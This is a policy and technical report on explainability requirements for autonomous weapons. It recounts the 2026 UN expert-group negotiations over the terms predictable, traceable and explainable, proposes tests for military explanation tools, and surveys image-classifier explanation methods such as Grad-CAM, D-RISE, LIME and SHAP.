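The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the 2 September debate, not an official record. By then the paragraph had become 40(c), and in den Bosch had dropped the word "adequate" from it as ambiguous. He told delegates that some of them still found its terms problematic but others saw them as a crucial condition for using such weapons lawfully. He asked them to discuss the concepts instead of whether to delete the paragraph.

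Russia objected that it did not know what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define the terms but could not agree to mention them without definitions. The objection has some merit, since researchers also use the terms differently. But definitions would probably not have persuaded Russia to accept a binding rule. A week later it told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for any additional preventive restrictions on such weapons.

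Pakistan gave the fullest defence of requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Before an attack, a human has to judge whether using the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. People can make that judgement only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and the judgement is meaningful only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an attack, states have to hold individuals to account and investigate suspected violations, which Pakistan argued they cannot do without traceability and explainability.

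Pakistan's argument supports keeping both words, but not every investigation needs both traceability and explainability. If a strike goes wrong because someone failed to update a database entry, investigators can find the cause from the records alone, so traceability is enough. They need explainability when the entry was correct but the score was wrong.

Other states wanted to keep the requirement but soften it. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Australia proposed a qualifier such as "adequately", so that a system would have to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with the law. Singapore and Japan also supported a French proposal to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". A qualifier would sensibly allow less explanation for a radar munition at sea than for a classifier used over a village, but it would also let each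 state decide how much is enough.

Britain's suggestion was the most specific about explanations. It wanted a weapon's "performance, behaviour and outputs" to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. Unlike most of the other texts, the suggestion specifies what must be explained and to whom, but it does not include investigators. Britain also proposed dropping "traceable". It said the word's technical meaning concerns the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, data and decision logic, which is so close to explainability that one word would do.

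The merger would have lost the difference between explaining a decision and keeping the records behind it. Engineers might be able to explain the lorry's score on the night of the strike but fail to keep the video frame or the classifier version, so that a year later nobody could reproduce the explanation.

Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama supported the requirement. Mexico saw the concepts as a foundation for human control and accountability. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, since any responsible user would want them, but did not mention the other two concepts in its remarks on the paragraph.

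Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed getting around the dispute by spreading the substance of the four terms through the text instead of listing them in one paragraph. It accepted that the terms lacked settled meanings but argued that they were relevant to existing law, because nobody can judge proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. It thought the text already covered most of their substance and that the main gap was traceability. To fill that gap, it proposed a sentence recommending that states keep "records such as operational logs" sufficient to review how the weapon functioned. That sentence would have been more useful to an investigator than the word "traceable", because an army can check whether it has kept its logs.

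### What the group adopted

The word "explainable" was dropped. The draft that in den Bosch circulated on 3 September had already weakened the requirement. Earlier wording required states to ensure that the use and effects of a weapon "are understood", while the new wording required them to ensure that these "can be understood". According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he made the change because an understanding is difficult to ensure. He also acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed terms of humanitarian law.

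According to the United Nations transcript, Peru still counted reliability, predictability and traceability among the draft's achievements that afternoon. Chile regretted that the draft no longer included explainability as well.

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version removes all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The following week, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch summarised what replaced them. According to the transcript, he described measures for reducing risk, underpinned by a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances "can be understood".

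The last bargaining took place in informal meetings among the treaty's parties, and it is hard to establish who insisted on the deletion. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not link either to these four words. Austria complained more generally of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" made at the last minute. On 2 September the United States had criticised several paragraphs for misstating humanitarian law or exceeding the group's mandate. It opposed the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate, arguing that existing prohibitions already covered the matter.

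"Can be understood" is weaker than "explainable" in two ways. First, understanding only has to be possible, so a weapon might meet the standard even if the officer who launches it has never read the test results. Second, the standard covers the weapon's use and effects, not how it gets from input to output. Suppose tests show that 6 of every 20 lorries an autonomous weapon attacks will be civilian. A commander who knows this understands the weapon's effects well enough to refuse to launch it near farms, even if she has no idea why it picks one lorry over another. The adopted wording does not seem to require anyone to know why.

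Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development. This matters for explanation because engineers have to decide early what a system will record and whether a tool can examine it. After the adoption, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the things still missing. If a supplier retrains a classifier on new pictures, an old explanation may no longer describe how it works, and a review would be the natural time to notice this.

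The text also leaves out the software that armies now use to recommend targets, because it covers only weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. On the final day, in den Bosch said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to be covered even when its crew uses the manual mode, while Maven would not, because it relies on people to carry out the attack.

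On the same day, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations and did not require states to share source code or training data. Turkey's statement does not determine how other states must read the text. But investigators from outside the army that fired would find it hard to test an explanation of a score without access to the model and perhaps its data, and Turkey has made clear that it would not regard refusing that access as a breach.

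### Two more years

The treaty's Review Conference closed early on Saturday 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

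Supporters of explainability can therefore try to restore the word, but they will be negotiating with many of the same governments under a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Even if they succeed, the new text might be only a recommendation. In the meantime, a state that uses an opaque system breaks no specific rule on explanation. It would have to answer under the general law on attacks only if its forces could not verify their targets or foresee the effects.

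### What the wording leaves open

If paragraph 39(c) had survived intact, an army trying to comply with it would know that its weapons had to be explainable, but not whether a coloured map of the lorry was enough or whether the tool had to give reasons for and against treating the lorry as a launcher. It also would not know whether it needed an explanation for each attack or one general account of the weapon.

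The British and NATO principles leave the same choices to whoever decides what is "appropriate". They set no measure of faithfulness, so a supplier could deliver a tool that highlights the launch rails when the score depended on the sand. A false explanation arguably gives nobody an appropriate understanding, but the principles include no test for detecting one.

They also set no time limit, so a tool too slow for an analyst to use could still comply. They do not specify whether a strike may go ahead when the tool fails to produce an explanation or when the explanation shows that the system relied on the wrong thing.

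## What conditions would an explanation tool have to meet?

An army that wanted to buy an explanation tool for its lorry classifier would need conditions that a tool can fail, and the existing policies set none. The nearest thing to an official starting point comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US Congress until 2021. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, set out recommendations on records, audits and explanations that the Commission also attached to its final report. Together with proposals from other work, they suggest eight conditions:

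1. Coverage: the tool explains the individual attack, or reports that it cannot.
2. Faithfulness: altering the factor that the tool names changes the score more than altering other factors does.
3. Stability: a trivial change to the input does not change the explanation.
4. Smallest change: the tool gives the smallest change to the input that would have kept the object off the target list.
5. Reach: the explanation extends past the model to the records, training data, software version and settings behind the score.
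6. Usability: the intended reader can use the explanation in the time available.
7. Replay: the army records everything at the time, seals the record, and can run the system again from it.
8. Independent measurement: someone other than the supplier has measured how often the tool is wrong.

No source proposes the whole list. Horvitz and colleagues recommend versions of reach, usability, replay and independent measurement. Other authors ask for something close to coverage, faithfulness and smallest change. This report adds stability, sealed records and most of the tests below, drawing partly on how researchers check explanation tools on ordinary image classifiers.

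### Explaining one attack

A killing seems to require what *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) calls a "local" explanation, one that covers a single decision. Kovite opens her essay with a remark by Liz O'Sullivan, who had quit her job in protest at her company's work. O'Sullivan wrote that when someone asks "Why did you kill that person", having no answer at all "simply will not do".

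Local explanations are not always available. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) quotes the EU's expert group on AI, which conceded in 2019 that it is not always possible to explain why a model gave a particular output. The paper treats traceability as the minimum in such cases. Traceability may be enough for an investigator, but it gives an analyst no grounds for approving a strike. A tool should be able to report that it cannot explain an output, since a tool that always gives an explanation will sometimes give a false one.

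To test coverage, an engineer can hide everything the tool named and run the classifier again. Suppose the tool attributes the lorry's score of 0.86 to the launch rails and the driver's cab. If the score is still 0.80 with both hidden, the tool has left most of it unexplained and should have reported this. It fails if it shows its usual coloured map without a warning. Horvitz and colleagues make a related recommendation, that the system alert the operator when conditions differ significantly from those it was trained for.

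### Checking that the explanation is true

Kwik and Van Engers want explanations to be accurate as well as persuasive, because trust in a weapon should come from understanding it. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) proposes military explanations in several layers and ties the first layer to the model's internal states, so that the explanation isn't entirely made up afterwards. This helps, but a tool could tie its explanation to a part of the model that made little difference to the score. An experiment on the classifier would check the explanation's accuracy more directly.

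Let s(x) be the score for frame x, and let x₍ᵢ₎ be the same frame with factor i hidden. The effect of factor i is

eᵢ = |s(x) − s(x₍ᵢ₎)|.

If the tool names factor k, it passes when eₖ, the drop in score from hiding k, is greater than eⱼ for every other factor j of similar size in the picture. Suppose hiding the rails lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.31, a drop of 0.55, and hiding the sand lowers it to 0.82, a drop of 0.04. The tool passes on this frame if it named the rails and fails if it named the sand.

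The experiment can give misleading results. A grey patch over the rails makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so the patch itself may lower the score. Engineers can reduce this problem by filling the gap with something plausible, such as an ordinary load of hay. They also need to test combinations of regions, because if either the rails or the shape of the cab is enough for a high score, hiding just one barely changes the score. Only hiding both shows that they matter. A picture divided into 50 regions takes 50 runs to test each region alone and another 1,225 to test every pair.

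Stability matters because an analyst watches video, and the lorry hardly changes from one frame to the next. If the coloured map jumps from the rails to the sand between frames, she can't base a decision on either explanation. Testers can run the tool on the next frame, or on a slightly brightened copy of the same frame, confirm that the score has barely moved, and check whether the tool still highlights the same factor.

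A tool that names a different factor may still be right, because the classifier itself may have switched from the rails to the sand. Engineers have to repeat the hiding experiment on both frames before they conclude that the tool is wrong. Stability is also worth little without faithfulness, since a tool that always coloured the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable whatever the classifier relied on.

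### The change that would have spared the lorry

*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) defines explainability broadly enough to include contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why A and not B?" For the lorry, the question is why the system nominated it as a target instead of leaving it alone. A counterfactual can answer this precisely. To get the lorry off the list, the tool should find the input x′ that

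minimises d(x, x′) subject to s(x′) ≤ t,

where d measures how far x′ is from x and t is the engagement threshold.

The usefulness of the explanation depends heavily on the choice of d. If d adds up changes to pixels, the smallest change may be a faint speckle that no human would notice, because slight changes to a picture can greatly alter a neural network's output. Such an explanation would be correct but useless. It is more helpful if x′ changes only things that could really have been different at the farm, and d counts how many of them change.

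Suppose t is 0.7. Replacing the sand with grass gives 0.82, so the lorry stays on the list. Removing the barn gives 0.66, and removing the tarpaulin gives 0.4. Either removal alone would have kept the lorry off the list, and the analyst needs to know about both. She can check the tarpaulin with a second drone. The barn should worry her, because many harmless lorries are parked next to barns.

The test has two parts, and a tool can fail either one. Engineers feed x′ back into the classifier to confirm that the score falls to 0.7 or below, then search the permitted changes for a smaller one that also lowers the score that far. A tool that passes still needs the hiding experiment, because one counterfactual can fit several reasons for the score.

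The tool should also display the threshold. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) observes that people understand some behaviours of autonomous systems better when the explanation includes the conditions that enabled them. The threshold is one such condition, and the lorry's score is only 0.16 above it.

### Past the model

Horvitz and colleagues describe a chain in which a classifier's output goes into a system that ranks targets, and the ranking goes into a tool that matches weapons to targets. Kwik and Van Engers point out that a system may be opaque as a whole even if people can interpret every model in it. So an explanation of the lorry's 0.86 could be accurate even if there is a serious error elsewhere, such as a phone signal that somebody entered twice.

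Horvitz and colleagues want developers to document where training and test data came from, how people labelled the data, how the model performs at its chosen thresholds, how systems depend on each other, and when a system needs retesting. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* argues that traceability has to involve designers and developers as well as operators.

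The army can test reach by planting an error during an exercise. Testers secretly lower the threshold, install an older version of the classifier, or record one phone signal twice. They then ask an analyst to find the cause using only the explanation and the records linked to it. The tool fails if it gives her a detailed map of the lorry but no way to discover the duplicate signal. A supplier who sells only software for explaining models can't meet this condition alone, because the army has to keep the records and connect them to the tool.

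### In the time available

Horvitz and colleagues want the amount of explanation to suit the reader and the time available. According to NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a summary of one chapter of the Commission's final report, giving people enough information without overloading them is an unsolved problem.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* recommends that designers consult representative samples of everyone with a stake in the system, because there is no detailed definition of an explainable autonomous system that they can reuse. Consulting these people is sensible, but they may like an explanation that doesn't help them.

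A better test measures whether the tool improves analysts' decisions. Testers could give analysts 100 recorded recommendations, 30 of which are known to be wrong, and allow them only the time they would have on duty. Half the analysts would use the explanation tool. The tool passes if they reject more of the 30 wrong recommendations than the other analysts, without also rejecting more of the 70 right ones. Horvitz and colleagues similarly recommend measuring how well people and machines perform as a team.

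A tool's screen layout may affect how its users interpret the information. In intelligence research, the order of information alone influenced analysts' interpretations. A tool that shows "0.86, rocket launcher" in large type before the evidence might do worse than one that shows the same content in the opposite order.

### A record that someone can run again

The Commission's most important recommendation for investigators is that AI systems keep audit trails. If a soldier uses a weapon with AI in it and the result violates the law of war, Horvitz and colleagues write, a tribunal should be able to "re-create what happened" from audit trails and other documents. They think proper accountability would be "elusive if not impossible" unless policies require the necessary technology. They want logs to include the system's recommendations or actions, the reasons for them on each input, and the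 internal states that mattered. This would make systems more expensive, which they accept. They also noted that nobody had yet developed standards for such audit trails.

A record made at the time is valuable because the supplier may later retrain the classifier, and because someone who wanted to avoid blame would otherwise have months to try several explanation tools and keep the most flattering result.

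Sealing the record addresses the second problem. A computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from the whole record, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The unit sends the code to an office outside its chain of command on the night of the strike. To test this, an outside engineer runs the stored classifier on the stored frame with the stored settings, and should get 0.86 and the same explanation. She then changes one pixel in a copy of the record and checks that the code no longer matches.

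Some designs make replay difficult. An attack by a classifier that keeps learning in the field can be replayed only if its weights are saved for every attack. Designers may also build in randomness so that an enemy cannot learn to manipulate the weapon, and then the record must include the random numbers. Kwik and Van Engers suggest that armies may have to freeze the software or remove the randomness, which would make the weapon somewhat less versatile.

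Some weapons are destroyed on impact, and their records are lost unless they are transmitted first. But one of the main military reasons for autonomy is to keep a weapon working where it has no communication link, so the weapons that operate furthest from human supervision may leave the poorest records. An army could keep a copy of the software and settings from before launch, but without the last images an investigator could only guess what input the classifier had received.

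### Measuring the tool's mistakes

The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, considers independent audits and evaluations central to any AI accountability system. Horvitz and colleagues agree that self-assessment alone may not be enough. When they wrote, the United States had no external oversight mechanism specific to AI in national security. They listed ways to measure the reliability of explanations as future work.

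To measure a tool's error rate, a tester needs cases where she already knows the right answer. She could train a classifier on pictures in which every launcher stands on sand, every civilian lorry stands on tarmac, and a grey box covers every vehicle, so the classifier can only be using the background. If the tool then names the sand or tarmac in 150 of 200 new pictures, it is wrong a quarter of the time.

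A quarter sounds bad, but someone has to set the limit before seeing the result, or any result could be called acceptable. An artificial classifier may be easier or harder to explain than the real one, so the tester should repeat the hiding experiment on a sample of real nominations, which requires access to the real classifier. A tester from another branch of the same government could protect secrets better than a foreign auditor, but would be less reassuring to a foreign victim's family.

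### Different readers, conflicting conditions

Few people need all eight conditions at once.

| Reader | Time | Needs most | Can largely do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator deciding about the lorry | Minutes or less | Coverage, faithfulness, smallest change, usability | A sealed record |
| Developer before delivery | Months | Faithfulness, stability, reach into the training data | An explanation of one real attack |
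| Investigator after a strike | Weeks or more | Coverage, faithfulness, reach, replay | Brevity |

All three benefit from independent measurement, since none has much reason to rely on a tool whose error rate only the supplier knows. The operator also depends on the developer's work. Kwik and Van Engers describe how an American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Investigators found that too little effort had gone into looking for weaknesses during design, so the operators did not know about them either. Kwik and Van Engers doubt that a commander in the field has time for a technical analysis, and think it is more realistic to explain the system during development and give commanders clear rules about where not to use it.

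The needs of the operator and the investigator conflict most obviously over length, since the operator wants one line about the rails and the tarpaulin and the investigator wants every factor, record and setting. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* proposes putting everything in a single package, from which different people take different parts. It distinguishes six kinds of recipient, including people affected by a decision and outside examiners such as auditors.

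This works better than producing two separate explanations, which might contradict each other. But whoever decides what goes into the operator's line also decides what to leave out, and if it omits the barn, she may approve a strike she would have refused. The record should include exactly what was on her screen, or the investigator may blame her for ignoring a warning she never received.

More faithful explanations take longer to produce. If one run of the classifier takes a fiftieth of a second, testing 50 regions takes one second, but testing every pair takes about 25 seconds more. An operator with half a minute to decide might run only the shorter test and miss cases in which either of two factors is enough to produce the result. An investigator has more time and no reason to skip the pairs.

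Nearly every condition also conflicts with secrecy. An explanation such as "Without the tarpaulin, the lorry would have scored 0.4" is as useful to an enemy who wants to hide a launcher as it is to an analyst. Horvitz and colleagues warn that access to audit trails could help an adversary work out how an algorithm operates and attack it. NSCAI adds that new monitoring equipment can create openings for espionage. Armies can restrict access to the tool, but that makes independent measurement harder to arrange.

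### What explains the explanation tool?

An explanation tool is itself an algorithm, and it may be opaque too. If nobody should rely on an opaque classifier, it seems that nobody should rely on an opaque tool to explain it. The same objection would apply to a third algorithm that explained the tool, and to every further algorithm added to explain the one before it.

The usual response to this regress is that the tool has to be tested but doesn't have to be explained. Engineers can check its output without using the tool or knowing how it reached its result. If it identifies the rails as the part of the picture that affected the classifier's score, they can hide the rails, run the classifier again and read the new score. The regress stops there because anyone can follow this procedure.

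Testing an explanation tool shows less when no human reads the explanation. Salmanowitz suggests that designers could in theory program an autonomous weapon to attack only if its own explanation meets set criteria. The classifier described earlier flags 19 launchers and 60 civilian lorries at a threshold of 0.7. If the extra check blocked 45 of the lorries and wrongly blocked 2 of the launchers, the weapon would attack 17 launchers and 15 civilian lorries. That would be a great improvement, but nearly half of the targets would still be civilian, so the check would not make the weapon fit for use near farms.

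If testing is enough for the explanation tool, it might seem to be enough for the classifier too. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) treats measured performance as an alternative to explanation. Its examples include an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. People could reasonably use such a system without an explanation of any particular landing, and the same might seem true of a classifier that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

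Anyone who accepts an opaque but tested explanation tool weakens part of the demand for explainable weapons, because they cannot then argue that opacity alone disqualifies a weapon. They need a further reason to treat the weapon's classifier differently.

One reason is that engineers can check the tool's explanation on the frame in question, in seconds and without harming anyone. Suppose the classifier labels a lorry as carrying a launcher. Past tests show how often it is right about lorries in general, but somebody has to look under the tarpaulin to find out whether it is right about this one. Another reason is that a family or a tribunal asks why one particular person died, which an error rate cannot explain. A tested tool can provide an explanation, with a known chance that it is wrong.

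Neither reason is decisive. The tool may fail on the same unusual pictures as the classifier, so an error rate measured on ordinary pictures could be too low for the cases where an explanation matters most. The case for explanation also varies with the task. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* considers explanation most suitable when people cannot fully specify the problem and the inputs may be wrong. Attacks on lorries in farming country fit that description, because a lorry's status depends on its use that day and the intelligence about it may be old. Shooting down missiles over open sea is more like landing an aircraft, because testers can reproduce the conditions fairly well. A good record in realistic trials might justify using the weapon without an explanation of each shot, but investigators would still need the records if it hit an airliner.

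## How well can present methods explain an image classifier's choice of target?

Present methods can usually show which parts of a picture affected a classifier's score. They are less reliable at showing how each part affected it, and an analyst generally has to run the classifier again to learn what the score would have been for a different picture. Researchers developed the best-known methods between 2016 and 2020, mostly for ordinary photographs. Work from 2025 and 2026 has adapted them to drone, satellite and radar images and raised new doubts about how researchers test them.

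### Heat maps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe a widely used way to make a heat map, the coloured map that displays a feature attribution. The method suits image networks whose layers keep track of where things are in the picture. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, one for each visual pattern that the network has learned to detect, and a cell holds a high number if the pattern occurs in that part of the picture. Grad-CAM works as follows:

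1. Choose a category, such as "rocket launcher", and take the network's raw score for it, y.
2. For each grid Aᵏ, calculate how much y would change if each cell rose slightly, and average the results over all the cells. This average is the grid's weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
4. Set negative values to zero, since they probably belong to other categories, and stretch the result over the picture.

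In symbols, the map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Computing it takes one run of the network and part of a backward pass, so it could be fast enough for an analyst's work, but the user needs access to the network's internals. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a drone frame 1,400 pixels wide, each cell would be 100 pixels across, so a lorry 60 pixels long could fit inside one. The map could then show that the lorry mattered, but not whether the rails or the cab did.

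*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* gives an example in which a classifier scored a whaling ship 28% for "training ship", a mostly civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. A heat map showed that the military score came from the harpoon, so the operator could discount it. The example illustrates how such maps can help but doesn't measure how often they do. It also depends on the operator recognising the harpoon, because a heat map shows which part of the image affected the score but not what the network classified that part as.

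Other heat maps work pixel by pixel. The simplest colours each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as a blank picture gradually changes into the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the picture. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM to get a sharper map.

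All of these explain a single score. An object detector, which is closer to what a drone operator would use, also draws a box around each object it finds. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which explains the box and the label together. It covers random parts of the picture, typically 5,000 times, and runs the detector on each version. Each pattern's weight is the product of three numbers: how much the closest new box overlaps the original, how similar the category scores are, and how confident the detector is that the box contains any object. If the box barely moves (0.9) but the category scores change a lot (0.4), and confidence stays at 1, the weight is 0.36. Adding up the weighted patterns gives a map of the parts that had to be visible for the detector to produce the same box and label.

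D-RISE doesn't need access to the detector's internals, and it can produce explanations for objects the detector missed. An investigator could use it to check whether the network responded to any part of a school bus that it failed to mark. But on a fast processor of the time, it took about 70 seconds per picture with one detector and 170 with another, which is too slow for an analyst with half a minute.

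Petsiuk and colleagues also tested whether D-RISE could reveal an error they had planted. They put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant in the training pictures, then moved the dot around in new pictures. The detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only a dot, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. The paper gives examples and an average map but no success rate. Still, this kind of test would expose a launcher classifier that had learned to rely on sand in the background.

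Their headline figures are less informative. The hottest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the object's box 97% of the time, compared with 52% for Grad-CAM. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, points out that such scores measure whether a map finds the object, not whether it gives the reason for the decision. If a detector recognised launchers by the sand, a faithful map would highlight the sand and score badly. D-RISE did only slightly better than the simple gradient map on a test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness. In that test, testers remove the hottest pixels first and measure how quickly the detection fails (0.0440 against 0.0464, where lower is better).

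### Fitting a simpler model nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the classifier with a simple formula that behaves similarly for pictures close to the one in question. The tool divides the frame into regions, hides random combinations of them, and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each visible region. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, set it out, the tool looks for the formula g that minimises

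Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g),

where f is the classifier, x′ runs over the altered pictures, π gives more weight to those closest to the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The points for each region are the explanation.

A formula that adds a fixed amount for each visible feature goes wrong when one feature can stand in for another. Suppose the lorry scores 0.86 if either the rails or the cab is visible and 0.10 if both are hidden. The best formula with equal weights starts from 0.29 and adds 0.38 for each feature. It predicts that hiding the rails would lower the score to 0.67, below the threshold of 0.7, but the score would stay at 0.86. The formula is off by 0.19 on all four pictures, so an analyst could at least see the problem if the tool displayed its error.

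LIME was designed for classifiers, and *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that when people apply it to detectors, it explains the label but not the position of the box. *Det-LIME* (2026), which is meant for finding marine mammals, adapts LIME to detectors and to pictures with several objects.

### Dividing the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a method from game theory for dividing winnings fairly among players who contributed unequally. An invented example shows how it works. A decision-support system rates the lorry on three inputs: its silhouette matches a launcher (A), it stands inside a listed military area (B), and something nearby is emitting radio signals (C). An engineer runs the system on every combination:

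| Inputs present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

How much credit should the location get? On its own it raises the score by 0.40, from 0.10 to 0.50. Added last, it raises it by 0.55, from 0.35 to 0.90. The Shapley value avoids choosing by averaging over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

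| Order of arrival | Rise due to A | Rise due to B | Rise due to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.075 |

The general formula for input i among n inputs is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

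where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, v(S) is the score with only those inputs present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The three values add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The location record accounts for nearly 60% of that rise. An analyst who thought she was looking at a silhouette match would learn that the score depended more on a list somebody had compiled, and she could ask when anyone last checked it.

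Calculating SHAP's credits exactly requires running the model on every combination of present and absent inputs. Three inputs need only eight runs, but a picture divided into 50 regions has about a million billion combinations, so SHAP samples them or hides regions in groups. Somebody also has to decide what replaces an absent input. For a table of records, SHAP typically substitutes values from other cases in the data, and a different choice of substitutes can change the credits.

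### Changing the input

A counterfactual tool changes the input until the lorry drops off the list. With a threshold of 0.7, the eight scores are enough to find such changes. The lorry scores 0.60 without the silhouette match and 0.35 without the location record, so removing either would have kept it off the list. Without the radio signals it scores 0.80 and stays on. The silhouette match got about half as much credit as the location, yet the nomination depended on both.

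One way to make a realistic change to a picture is inpainting, in which a user marks a region and an image generator fills it in. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) used inpainting to alter seals in drone pictures and then ran a detector on them again. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) also uses image generators to examine detectors that work on aerial images. Whatever the tool's other faults, the new score shows how the classifier responds to the altered picture. But a generator that removes the tarpaulin may also change the shadows or blur the rails, so the analyst can't tell which change lowered the score.

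### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read instead. She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also objected that a heat map highlights part of an image without showing what the network does with that part. She denied that readable models are generally less accurate, and said that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on records with meaningful entries.

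The lorry example fits her argument. The army could replace the system with a printed rule that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.25 for the silhouette, 0.475 for the location and 0.075 for radio signals. This rule differs from the original by at most 0.075 on any combination of inputs, and with the threshold at 0.7 it nominates the same combinations. An officer could check it by hand. Real systems combine far more than three inputs, though, and the silhouette input is itself the output of an image classifier.

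In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) take the more common view that deep neural networks often outperform simpler models on images. Researchers have therefore tried to make the networks easier to understand. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores named features, such as "launch rails" or "tarpaulin", and a simple formula turns the scores into a decision. An analyst can then reject "launch rails" if she sees none. But the part that scores the features remains opaque, and it might give "launch rails" a high score because the image contains sand. *SL-CBM* (2026) tests for this by measuring how much the image area behind each feature's score overlaps the area where people marked that feature.

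*Soft-CAM* (2025) makes medical image classifiers that produce their own heat maps. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a network assign credit to groups of features instead of single ones. It proves that credit for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features. LIME's difficulty with the rails and the cab is a specific case of this problem. None of these results shows that a readable network can match the best detectors on small vehicles seen from a drone.

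### DARPA's programme

From 2017 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for some of this work through a programme called Explainable AI. The programme aimed to produce models that people could understand without a serious loss of performance, and explanations that would help users judge when to trust a system. Its teams worked on sorting through large amounts of data for analysts and on explaining the decisions of autonomous systems in simulation.

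The programme helped produce D-RISE and left a public collection of software. In a 2021 retrospective, its managers concluded that different users need different explanations and that there was still no universal solution. The programme made better tools and better ways to study them, but it did not produce a method that an army could certify as faithful for any classifier it bought.

### Maps that survive scrambling

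If a saliency map looks the same after an engineer replaces a network's weights with random numbers, it cannot have been showing what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on several networks, including one trained on a large collection of photographs, whose layers they randomised from the output backwards. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

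Grad-CAM and the simple gradient passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. The numbers in its maps changed, but the outline of a bird was still visible after much of the network had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. This is a serious risk with vehicles, because a map that traces a lorry's outline makes it look as though the classifier relied on the lorry, whether or not it did.

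*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the test shows, because it found that the result depends on the pictures. When each picture combined several objects and only one of them determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. A failure therefore doesn't rule out a method for every use, and testers should run the check on the pictures and task they care about.

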